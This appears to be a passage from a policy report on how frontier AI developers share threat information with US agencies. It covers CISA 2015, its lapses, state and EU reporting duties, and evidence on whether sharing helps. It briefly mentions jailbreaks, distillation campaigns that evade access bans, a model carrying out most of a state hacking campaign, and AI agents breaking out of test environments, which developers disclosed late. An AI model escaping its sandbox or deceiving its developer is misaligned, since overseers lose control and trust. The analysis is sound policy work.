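The company has to meet certain conditions, according to the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). The information must fit the law's definitions, and the company must share it to protect a computer system or the data on it. The company must also remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. For example, a company that reports a phishing email can usually include the sender's address but not the recipients' names.

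Companies also have to be selective about what they share. According to the guidance, the law might not cover the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive, or network logs shared in bulk, although it does cover indicators extracted from them. A developer's evidence is often in long transcripts, so someone has to extract the relevant parts before the company can safely share them.

Protection from lawsuits depends on where the company sends the information. It applies when a company shares with another company, with an ISAC, or with Homeland Security's system, which accepts reports by web form, email or automatic feed. It also covers follow-up conversations about an indicator the company has already shared, and conversations with its federal regulator about a threat. A developer that goes straight to the NSA or the FBI gets the other protections but not this one, even if the FBI immediately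 forwards the report to Homeland Security.

This fits badly with the Memorandum 11 partnerships and the Super Intelligence Force's planned warning system, because officials outside Homeland Security lead both. A cautious lawyer might tell a developer to send its indicators to CISA first. Homeland Security automatically passes what it receives to the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and several other departments, so the NSA may still see them.

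Fear of antitrust law was probably exaggerated even before 2015. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Developers have more reason to worry about an agreement to hold back a dangerous model, which neither that statement nor CISA 2015 covers. The amendment by Senators Schiff and Banks was meant to cover such agreements.

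### An address, a distillation campaign and a pathogen

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines a cyber threat indicator as "information that is necessary to describe or identify" at least one of these:

- hostile probing of a system for weaknesses
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a vulnerability itself
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker
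- an attacker's remote control of a system
- the actual or potential harm from an incident
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.

A cybersecurity threat is an action "on or through an information system" that may result in an unauthorised attempt to harm the system or its information. The term excludes speech that the First Amendment protects and any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service".

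A malicious network address is covered. Under the government's guidance, for example, a company can share an address if its logs show that the address was used to test whether the company had repaired a recently discovered flaw.

It is doubtful whether a distillation campaign is covered, because the people behind it can open accounts and question the model without breaking into a server. China's Ministry of Commerce called distillation a widely used, neutral technique when it rejected the US accusations in September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The US agencies objected to industrial-scale extraction that violates terms of use, not to the technique itself, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* explains. If the campaigns did nothing more than violate those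 terms, the exclusion for terms of service might apply.

A developer's lawyer could still make a good case that the law covers them. The law excludes only actions that "solely" break consumer terms, and the operators also used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to get around Anthropic's ban on access from China. If that ban is a security control, a description of how they evaded it fits the definition fairly well. Some of the accounts may also have been under business contracts, which are arguably not consumer terms. But a developer would be relying on a legal argument rather than a clear rule. CNAS wants Congress to explicitly cover signs of distillation, such as unusual query patterns and coordinated extraction. It notes that Homeland Security's guidance did not mention AI even after a November 2025 update.

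The law almost certainly does not cover a user's suspicious questions about a pathogen. The danger is to people rather than a computer system, so a developer that reports the questions is not acting for a cybersecurity purpose. If the user got answers with a jailbreak, the jailbreak probably counts as a method of defeating a security control, but the questions and the user's name do not. CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that the law covers AI-related information only if it fits the law's definitions.

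Reporting the user is not automatically illegal. Another law, the Stored Communications Act, lets providers of certain communication services disclose messages to the government if they believe in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Even if the law applies to chatbots, a developer would find it hard to use to report someone who had asked six odd questions about growing a virus. Such cases are probably more common, and a developer would benefit from a government specialist's opinion on them. CISA 2015 therefore gives developers the least help in biology.

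### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress passed the law for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Congress renewed it on 12 November, let it lapse again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, and then extended it to the end of September. A stopgap funding law moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that companies struggle to make long-term plans for sharing when they don't know whether they can rely on the law.

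A company that shared indicators in October 2025, while the law had lapsed, cannot be sure it is protected if someone sues. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the February extension as retroactive to the original expiry date. But according to Bureaucracy Times, guidance from the agency CISA lists both gaps as periods without protection.

The lapses are a rough natural experiment, because companies lost their protection for reasons unrelated to the threats they faced. Supporters of the law had predicted serious damage. Daniel (2025), in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015*, warned of "a considerable blow to cybersecurity efforts". One legislative staffer quoted by CNAS expected information flows to fall by perhaps 80 to 90%. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) wrote more cautiously that sharing "may be chilled".

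Sharing does not seem to have declined sharply. Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He had argued publicly for renewal and co-wrote CNAS's warning that sharing would sharply decline without the law, so he had little reason to understate any decline.

But this is one person's impression, and the forecasts were mostly about losing the law for good. The law's protections were in force for about 88% of the year Daniel was describing. During the gaps, companies could still share under existing contracts, and many may have expected Congress to restore the law. The longer gap coincided with a government shutdown, so a fall in reports to agencies would have been hard to attribute to the law's lapse alone. Monthly counts of what companies sent to Homeland Security and to each other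 would be much better evidence.

Daniel did think that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. This matters for AI because many frontier developers are still setting up their arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* advised companies to keep reviewing their practices even after the first revival. An established bank might review its practices quickly and carry on sharing, but a developer with no settled practice might wait before sharing.

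The House of Representatives has passed an annual defence bill that would, in section 1706, extend the law through 2035, add a definition of AI and update the government's guidance, according to MeriTalk. It would also require the government to maintain its ability to share indicators in real time and to give voluntary technical help to the organisations that use them. A definition of AI would not by itself settle whether distillation is covered, because the doubt comes from the exclusion for terms of service.

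Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the Senate's version of the bill has no such extension. A vote to begin debate on it failed in July over unrelated disputes about Iran and defence spending. Senator Rand Paul's demand for free speech protections has blocked a separate renewal. In November, 35 business associations asked the negotiators to keep section 1706.

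In early December Congress was still arguing about government funding, and the White House had sent its requests for another stopgap, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. Previous stopgaps have included short extensions of CISA 2015, so another short extension seems more likely than a ten-year renewal before the deadline. If Congress passes neither, the law will lapse for a third time. A lapse would also threaten Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, which industry groups say depends on the law, according to Federal News Network.

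### The loss of CIPAC

CISA 2015 protects particular pieces of information, but officials and companies also need to discuss what the information means. For almost two decades they could do this through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Groups that advise the federal government must normally announce their meetings, let the public attend and keep open records. CIPAC was exempt, so an electricity company could describe a weakness in its network without making it public.

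Homeland Security closed CIPAC in March 2025. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lets government and companies meet again but lacks the old liability protections, so companies may want their lawyers present. CIPAC was organised by sector, and AI was never one of the sectors, so frontier developers probably lost less from its closure than electricity or water companies did. The closure may still make it harder for developers to warn those companies about an attack.

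### How well companies keep their promises

Legal protection removes reasons for companies to withhold information, but they must still want to share. Developers have promised several times to share information. By 2024, 16 companies had joined the voluntary White House commitments of 2023.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments to grade 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

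A company that protected its weights well but told nobody would also score zero. The method is even less suited to measuring private sharing, because an outsider can see that a company has joined the Frontier Model Forum but not whether it has ever sent the other members anything useful. The study is good evidence that companies don't make their promises easy to check, but weaker evidence that they break them.

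The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns for stricter control of AI, included information sharing as one of six categories in its AI Safety Index of July 2025. Outside experts graded seven companies using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. No company got better than a C+ overall. The index is a limited guide to what companies share with agencies, because a company may be open with the public and share little with agencies, or the reverse.

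Companies' behaviour offers some evidence that they will share information. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the NSA about their cryptography discoveries months before the public heard of them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out 80 to 90% of a hacking campaign, with people mainly supervising. The report was embarrassing for a company that advertises its safeguards, although it also showed how capable the model was.

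The withdrawal of Fable in June 2026 is a less reassuring example. Officials learned from Amazon about the weakness in Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness minor, so it might not have reported the problem without being asked. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but a voluntary system lets the company with the most to lose from a report decide whether a problem is serious enough to mention.

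### When sharing becomes expensive

In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security argued that voluntary sharing will weaken as disclosure becomes more costly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a month's delay to a new model would cost a developer $300 million, and its executives see a 2% chance of a report to the government causing one. The expected cost of the report is then $6 million. If the market grows tenfold and the cost of a delay grows with it, the expected cost rises to $60 million, while most of the benefit still goes to other people.

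The argument applies much more to some information than to others. A developer risks little by reporting distillation, because it is the victim and wants the government to act against its rivals in China. But reporting that its unreleased model can help someone make a virus more dangerous could delay the release or lead to new rules. Developers can therefore share a great deal and still leave out what agencies most need to know.

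Companies may also receive more than they give. The automated system that Homeland Security runs under CISA 2015 mainly distributes indicators from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Companies can contribute through it with strong legal protection, so legal risk is probably not the only thing holding them back. Writing a useful report takes skilled staff time, and a company can use everyone else's reports even if it sends none.

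A legal duty to share would change companies' incentives, because staying silent would then carry risk too. Critics reply that such duties produce minimal reports that lawyers write to avoid blame. An engineer might have told an agency, "We think this is the group from last spring, but we aren't sure." The official report would probably leave that out, since a wrong guess could count against the company later.

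Some evidence supports this concern. Since December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most listed US companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Some companies, afraid of missing the deadline, filed reports under the new rule while stating that they had not found the attack to be material. These reports were not very informative, and in May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to put them under a different heading so that investors could tell which attacks mattered.

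Lawyers restrict what companies write down even without a reporting duty. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* and found that lawyers often tell the investigators of an attack to keep recommendations out of their written reports, or to write no report, in case the company has to hand it over in a lawsuit. This suggests that the quality of a report depends heavily on who else may use it. A reporting duty with strong limits on how reports can be used could therefore produce better reports than a voluntary system without those limits.

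### Duties in California, New York and the EU

California, New York and the European Union have each decided that goodwill is not enough for the most serious incidents.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027 | AI Act, with reporting duties since August 2025 and enforcement since August 2026 |
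| What developers must report | Catastrophic harm; theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Broadly similar incidents | Serious incidents, such as death, serious harm to health or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
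| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for companies that follow the EU's code of practice |
| Do security agencies see it? | Only if state officials forward it | No automatic route | No automatic route |

These duties would cover very little of what agencies and developers now want to exchange. None clearly requires a developer to report a distillation campaign, a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone, or a user's questions about a pathogen. They mostly apply after serious harm has happened, so early warnings remain voluntary.

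California and the EU have very different rules on reporting stolen model weights. In California, a developer must report a theft only if it results in death or injury, so it might have no duty to tell the state if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and used them quietly for research. The EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious security breach that involves the theft of weights. A US developer that has signed the code could therefore have to tell EU officials about a theft that it need not report in California. Although the code is voluntary, the underlying duty to report serious incidents is legally binding.

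Even when a developer does report an incident, the people with the relevant intelligence may not see the report. California's emergency office can send reports to the federal government, but first has to consider trade secrets, the developer's cyber security and national security. The EU's AI Office is a regulator, and intelligence agencies in the EU belong to the member states. If a government's hackers caused an incident in both places, the two offices might each receive an accurate account of the damage without learning who was responsible.

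Federal law could require companies to report directly to CISA. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, covered companies will have to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The act also keeps the reports out of court, which should reduce companies' incentive to write as little as possible. But the requirement doesn't take effect until CISA issues a final rule. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline, and a lapse in Homeland Security's funding then forced it to cancel public meetings planned for spring 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). The White House has been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026.

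Whether it covers frontier developers will depend on the final text. Even if it does, the Congressional Research Service expects it to work alongside CISA 2015 rather than replace it.

A narrow reporting duty would make most sense for the few facts that developers have the strongest reasons to hide, especially the theft of model weights and the discovery that a model can help cause mass casualties. A developer could report these before anyone was hurt, with limits on how the government could use the information, like those in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Tentative suspicions are better left to voluntary channels, where an engineer can be wrong without breaking the law. California could improve its system sooner, because its Office of Emergency Services already has the power to forward reports. The office could agree with CISA now on which reports to send and how quickly.

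## Does sharing reduce harm? The record so far

Developers' reports to agencies are useful only if they prevent attacks or limit the damage. The channels for AI are too new to show whether the reports do either. The best evidence comes from older cyber security programmes, but most evaluators of those programmes counted messages and members, and few measured whether anyone was safer.

### Automated sharing since 2016

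CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing is a free service that passes threat indicators between participants' computers in real time. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security has reviewed it every two years. The latest audit, DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives these figures:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
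|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Two participants account for most of the swings in the last column. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a federal agency, which had contributed about 9 million indicators, stopped sharing them in 2022 because of unspecified security concerns about moving data into the system. A cyber security platform joined in March 2024 and supplied 89% of that year's indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the yearly total probably counts the same ones twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would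 have been about 1.5 million.

The fall in membership is harder to explain. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. Poor-quality information may also have driven some away. An audit covering 2019 and 2020, when membership was at its highest, found that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024). Participants told CISA they were bothered less by the number of indicators than by the difficulty of finding those relevant to their sector.

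For the 2025 audit, the inspector general asked 135 participants whether the service worked. Only ten replied, all of them private organisations, and they found it useful. Participants who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer. The auditors also checked 34 unclassified indicators and judged that CISA had shared them promptly, but they did not count the attacks that the indicators had blocked. The service costs about $1 million a month. At that rate, each indicator cost roughly $11 in 2023 and just over $1 in 2024. The drop came almost entirely from one new contributor, and nobody knows whether the extra indicators made the other participants any safer.

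According to the audit, CISA also sent 2,315 classified indicators to a small number of infrastructure companies in 2023. In 2024 it sent none, because it had decided that they cost more in technology and staff "than any assumed successes warranted". The word "assumed" suggests that CISA had not measured the successes. Its decision is a good reason not to build an expensive classified channel for malicious internet addresses. It is much weaker evidence about the value of sharing intelligence on weapons programmes or on who is behind an attack, which is a different kind of information.

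### Working groups and ISACs

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative relies on people talking to each other, which is harder to audit than an automatic feed. Its first big test came in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free tool inside a huge amount of other software. CISA used the collaborative to compare findings with security companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, examined the wider response in 2022 and found that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had feared. Sharing may have helped, but no authoritative source recorded how often attackers had used the flaw, so the board had little data for measuring the effect.

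The board found that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had the staff to deal with the vulnerability. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. A warning from CISA would have been much less useful to an organisation that couldn't spare those hours.

In 2023, GAO reviewed how 14 federal agencies share threat information with infrastructure operators and recommended that the government start measuring outcomes.

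Academic research on ISACs is largely theoretical. In a 2003 model, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn found that sharing lets companies reach the same level of security for less money, but tempts each company to let the others spend. A model can't establish whether real ISACs prevent attacks, and ISACs keep most of their exchanges private.

Researchers have learned more from open groups. During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 4,000 volunteers formed a coalition to share malicious web addresses. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) found that the coalition mostly collected addresses from existing sources, but that more of its addresses related to COVID-19 were new. Existing detection services had already flagged only 25% of these when the coalition listed them, compared with 58% of all its addresses. These figures measure how new the information was, which is more useful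 than a count of messages but doesn't show how much harm was avoided.

Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore got closer to measuring harm in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012). They sent the people responsible for websites that were spreading malware a detailed report, a brief report or nothing. After 16 days, 62% of the sites in the detailed group were clean, compared with 45% of those that got no report. Brief reports worked about as well as no report, and a second report from another source did not help. The websites were much simpler than an AI developer's network, but the experiment had a comparison group, which the government's audits lacked.

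### Salt Typhoon

Supporters of sharing often cite the response to Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of hackers whom US officials link to the Chinese state. By late 2024 officials knew the group had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. It had taken many call records, listened to some calls of political figures and reached the systems that companies use for court-ordered wiretaps.

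Information sharing between the government and companies helped uncover the campaign. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in January 2025 that the agency's staff had earlier spotted the same hackers on federal networks, before anyone connected them to the telecoms break-ins. That finding, together with tips from industry, led investigators to servers the hackers were renting. In December 2024 the White House said officials had identified the ninth victim after the government gave companies guidance on how to search for the intruders. If the guidance led to that discovery, it is one of the clearest public examples of sharing that worked, because a company found hackers it had missed.

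However, the campaign had probably been going on for one to two years by then, and officials could not say when the companies would be rid of the hackers. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries listed software flaws that the group had used. All the flaws were publicly known, and Cisco had issued a fix for one of them in 2018. The telecoms companies did not need secret intelligence to install that fix, but they might have installed it sooner if an agency had told them that a foreign state was using the flaw.

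Sharing therefore deserves credit for finding victims and helping them look for the intruders, but no public evidence shows that it prevented much of the theft. A fuller answer may never come, because the administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, while the board was investigating the case.

### Gold Eagle's first months

Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI, was already receiving and prioritising reports when it opened in July 2026, according to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). An official told reporters that a team of government and industry engineers was working on fixes, but that administrators were still working out how to share information about the flaws without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration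 unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The government gave no numbers then and does not appear to have published any since. Sean Cairncross, who presented the clearinghouse to the press, has since lost his job as National Cyber Director, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

Most of the specialists whom Cybersecurity Dive interviewed in August expected modest benefits at best. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who had criticised the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, pointed out that the clearinghouse can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants, while other researchers will keep scanning what they like and reporting to the software's maintainers. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thought the worry about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations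 had become much better at sorting real flaws from AI-generated nonsense.

Moussouris also said the Carnegie Mellon team that handles the reports did not have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. She added that the team's database would become a very attractive target, since a hacker who broke in would get many unrepaired flaws at once. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the clearinghouse and would rather rebuild CISA. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies in this business, and Lorenc's has its own coordination project. But Moussouris's concerns about staffing and security would apply whoever ran the clearinghouse.

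The specialists were more hopeful about what happens after someone writes a fix. Agencies know which industries interest foreign hackers, so they could tell developers which flaws to fix first and help infrastructure operators who cannot install a fix find other protection. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that smaller operators such as local governments could benefit most (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*).

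The officials' concern about leaks was reasonable. In October 2026 maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, planned a controlled release of fixes for two critical flaws. Some people who received advance warning passed it on without saying it was confidential. A consultant who had been told there was no embargo then posted it online, and the PHP Foundation had to make its announcement a day early, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* (2026). Amazon had already seen an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the embargo lifted, according to Hackaday (2026). So at least one attacker may have known about the flaws before the public leak, either from an earlier leak or by finding them independently. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, but a long embargo leaves users exposed if attackers already know about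 the flaws.

Lightwell, a private project run by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, offers a rough comparison. It has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java software since June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). The companies committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to it. The count of fixes comes from a business with a product to sell, and a fix helps only those who install it. But it is a better sign of progress than an announcement that reports have started to arrive.

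### More fixes than people can install

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in a single batch in October 2026, a record it attributed to AI-driven searches. In November it addressed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026). Customers must test and install these fixes, and many were already slow to do so before the number of fixes rose. In an EU survey, 45% of IT service management providers took more than three months to apply critical fixes to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review*. Nearly half of security teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees close or postpone reports of flaws without fully checking them because they lack time.

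Practitioners made the same point about Gold Eagle. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who said the project "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck". Coordination does not give companies more engineers or more hours when they can safely switch a system off to repair it.

Suppose a hospital's IT team can test and install 40 fixes a week, but 50 arrive. The backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 520 after a year. If the team installs fixes in order of arrival, a new fix will then wait 13 weeks. Another routine warning adds a fix to the end of the queue, so the next one waits slightly longer. But if an agency tells the hospital that attackers are using a particular flaw, the team can fix that flaw this week.

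Attackers are known to use only a small share of disclosed flaws. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363. At that rate, the hospital would need to prioritize, on average, fewer than one of the 50 fixes it receives each week. It can't ignore the others, because the count covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and AI can now turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within minutes. Still, a warning can help a team with no spare time if it changes the order of the work rather than merely adding to it.

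CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using follows this logic, and it gives federal civilian agencies a deadline to fix each one, typically three weeks. A senior CISA official told Congress that the catalogue was having a demonstrable effect on those agencies' security, according to The Record. But Krell noted that agencies were missing deadlines and that the list, which is useful partly because it is short, had passed 1,600 entries.

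Treating every warning as urgent can also cause harm, because emergency fixes often go into important systems without full testing. In November 2026, airlines, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft Outlook users all had disruptions, and many experts and officials suspected rushed fixes. But Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reported that only one outage, in an internal NSA communications system, had an explicit public link to a flaw found with AI. Microsoft and JPMorgan gave other explanations. The NSA case shows that even an agency with a lot of expertise can break something while repairing it.

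In September CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said that many infrastructure operators feared they were about to be "overwhelmed with vulnerabilities" (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). CISA could help them choose what to fix first, but it has lost about a third of its staff, and an agency short of analysts will find it easier to forward a warning than to work out who needs it.

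### How far this applies to AI developers

A frontier developer can act on shared information more easily than a hospital with a backlog, because it has plenty of engineers and can often deal with misuse of its model centrally. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable, for example, protected every copy of the model that the company was running, and customers didn't have to install anything. The same people also tend to target several developers, so an indicator from one developer is more likely to be useful to another than an indicator from a bank is to a water company. The low value of many automated indicators is therefore weak evidence against a small exchange between developers and agencies.

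Some of the old problems could be worse in a small group. If one of six developers stops sharing, the others may lose much of the information they receive, as happened with the automated service in 2022. Developers' security teams may already have much of what agencies send, as defence contractors did in the 2011 trial of NSA data.

The queue also returns whenever the victim is someone other than the developer. A developer can close the accounts of hackers who target water companies, but it can't repair the companies' pumps. Its models may also find flaws faster than anyone can fix them. In these cases the developer's staff and money do little to shorten the queue unless it pays for some of the repairs.

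Evidence from cyber security is least useful for judging whether sharing information reduces the threat of biological weapons. Cyberattacks are common enough that their number can be compared before and after a warning, but a successful exchange about a pathogen might leave nothing to count. The absence of a biological attack would not show that the exchange had worked.

### Measuring the benefit

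Moussouris wanted the government to record a baseline for Gold Eagle at the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". An older CISA programme lets outside researchers report flaws in federal agencies' systems. In 2023 it received 7,058 reports, of which 1,094 were valid, and agencies fixed 872 flaws, according to The Record. Gold Eagle could publish the same three basic figures without revealing any flaw, along with the number of users who had installed each fix after 30 days.

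Exchanges between agencies and developers would need other measures.

| Measure | What it would help to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Days between an agency learning of a threat and a developer receiving a usable warning | Whether secrecy rules cause harmful delays | A fast warning can still be useless |
| Share of warnings that contained something new | Whether agencies know more than developers | Recipients may flatter the agency or themselves |
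| Share of warnings that led to a change, such as a closed account or a stricter filter | Whether engineers can use the information | The change may not have stopped anything |
| Days between a developer discovering an incident and telling those at risk | Whether companies share in time | Companies choose when to say they discovered it |
| Attacks stopped after a warning, compared with similar targets that had no warning | Whether sharing reduces harm | Needs many attacks and a fair comparison |

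How long companies take to share information is worth measuring soon. In 2026, according to CNA, OpenAI and other developers disclosed several cases in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, often weeks or months after the incident and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out.

The last measure in the table is the most valuable and the hardest to get. CISA can't telephone hundreds of small utilities on the same day, so for less urgent warnings it could call them in random order and compare how quickly the utilities it had called and those still waiting made the fix. Urgent warnings should not be delayed for an experiment. This method would not work for frontier developers because there are too few of them. Government testers could instead imitate the attack that a classified warning describes, once before the developer receives the warning and once after.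 If the developer catches the second attack no sooner than the first, the warning has probably not helped.

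## Does a better-informed public make a country more resilient?

A public warning helps only if people believe it and can do something useful in response. Researchers have tested both conditions, though mostly with disinformation, phishing and natural disasters rather than AI. Governments have also warned whole countries, with mixed results.

### Warning people about manipulation

"Prebunking" means showing people how a form of manipulation works before they meet it. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made and tested 90-second videos about tricks such as frightening language and false choices. They ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and, within a day, asked some viewers to identify the trick in an example. Among the 22,632 people tested, those who had seen a video did about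 5% better than those who had not. The effect is small, but each view costs only a few cents, so a government could afford to show such a video to most of the country.

The protection people gain from training against misinformation fades. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), Maertens and colleagues had people play either Tetris or a game in which they spread fake news. When the researchers tested the fake-news players regularly, the benefit lasted at least three months. In another group of these players, left alone for two months, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. The regular tests probably acted as reminders. Sweden's last two brochures for citizens came six years apart, a much longer gap than the two months in the study.

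Some of the benefit of these games may also come from making players more suspicious of news in general. In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (2023), Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed earlier experiments and found that players had become more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. Leder and colleagues (2024) later found that practice with feedback helped players tell true headlines from false ones. Without such practice, a campaign against disinformation could make people doubt genuine warnings from their own government.

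Phishing is closer to the threats that agencies and AI developers discuss. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten fake phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Trained employees fell for them only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The content of the email mattered far more, with about 2% of staff clicking on a request to update their Outlook password but 31% clicking on a supposed change to the holiday policy. An attacker needs only one click, and in a water company with 100 staff, training might reduce the number from 31 to 29.

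Employees seem to be more useful for reporting phishing emails than for resisting them. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months. Teaching people who had clicked on phishing emails did not make them more careful. But enough employees used a button to report suspicious emails that the company could spot new campaigns quickly. One good report lets an IT team delete the same email from everyone else's inbox.

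### Getting people to prepare

Messages meant to frighten people change their attitudes, intentions and behaviour to some extent. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people, mostly from health research. On average, the messages shifted these outcomes by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of people who saw such a message would score above the average of those who did not. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger, and when people had to do it only once.

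Wood, Mileti and colleagues surveyed about 3,300 American households for *Communicating Actionable Risk for Terrorism and Other Hazards* (2012). They found that people prepared more if they had heard what to do from several sources and had seen others doing it. The perceived likelihood of a disaster mattered much less. A survey cannot rule out that people who were already preparing paid more attention to advice.

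*Improving Latino disaster preparedness using social networks* (Eisenman et al., 2009) randomly assigned low-income Latino residents of Los Angeles either to receive printed advice by post or to attend a small discussion group. Three months later, among people who had stored no water at the start, 67% of those who got the post had stored some, compared with 93% of those who went to a group. For a family communication plan, the figures were 42% and 70%. Only 187 people completed the study, and they reported their own behaviour. The study also had no group that received nothing, so it does not show how much the post achieved alone. Still, a government that relies on brochures may prepare fewer people than one that also runs discussion groups.

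False alarms can make later warnings less effective. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. They estimated 12 to 29% more deaths where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, presumably because people had learned to ignore warnings. An agency that issued a grave warning each time a new AI model was released could lead IT managers to ignore its warnings too.

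### The colour-coded terror alerts

The US government introduced its Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. It had five levels, from green (low risk) to red (severe). The national level never fell below yellow, the middle one. Officials used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives.

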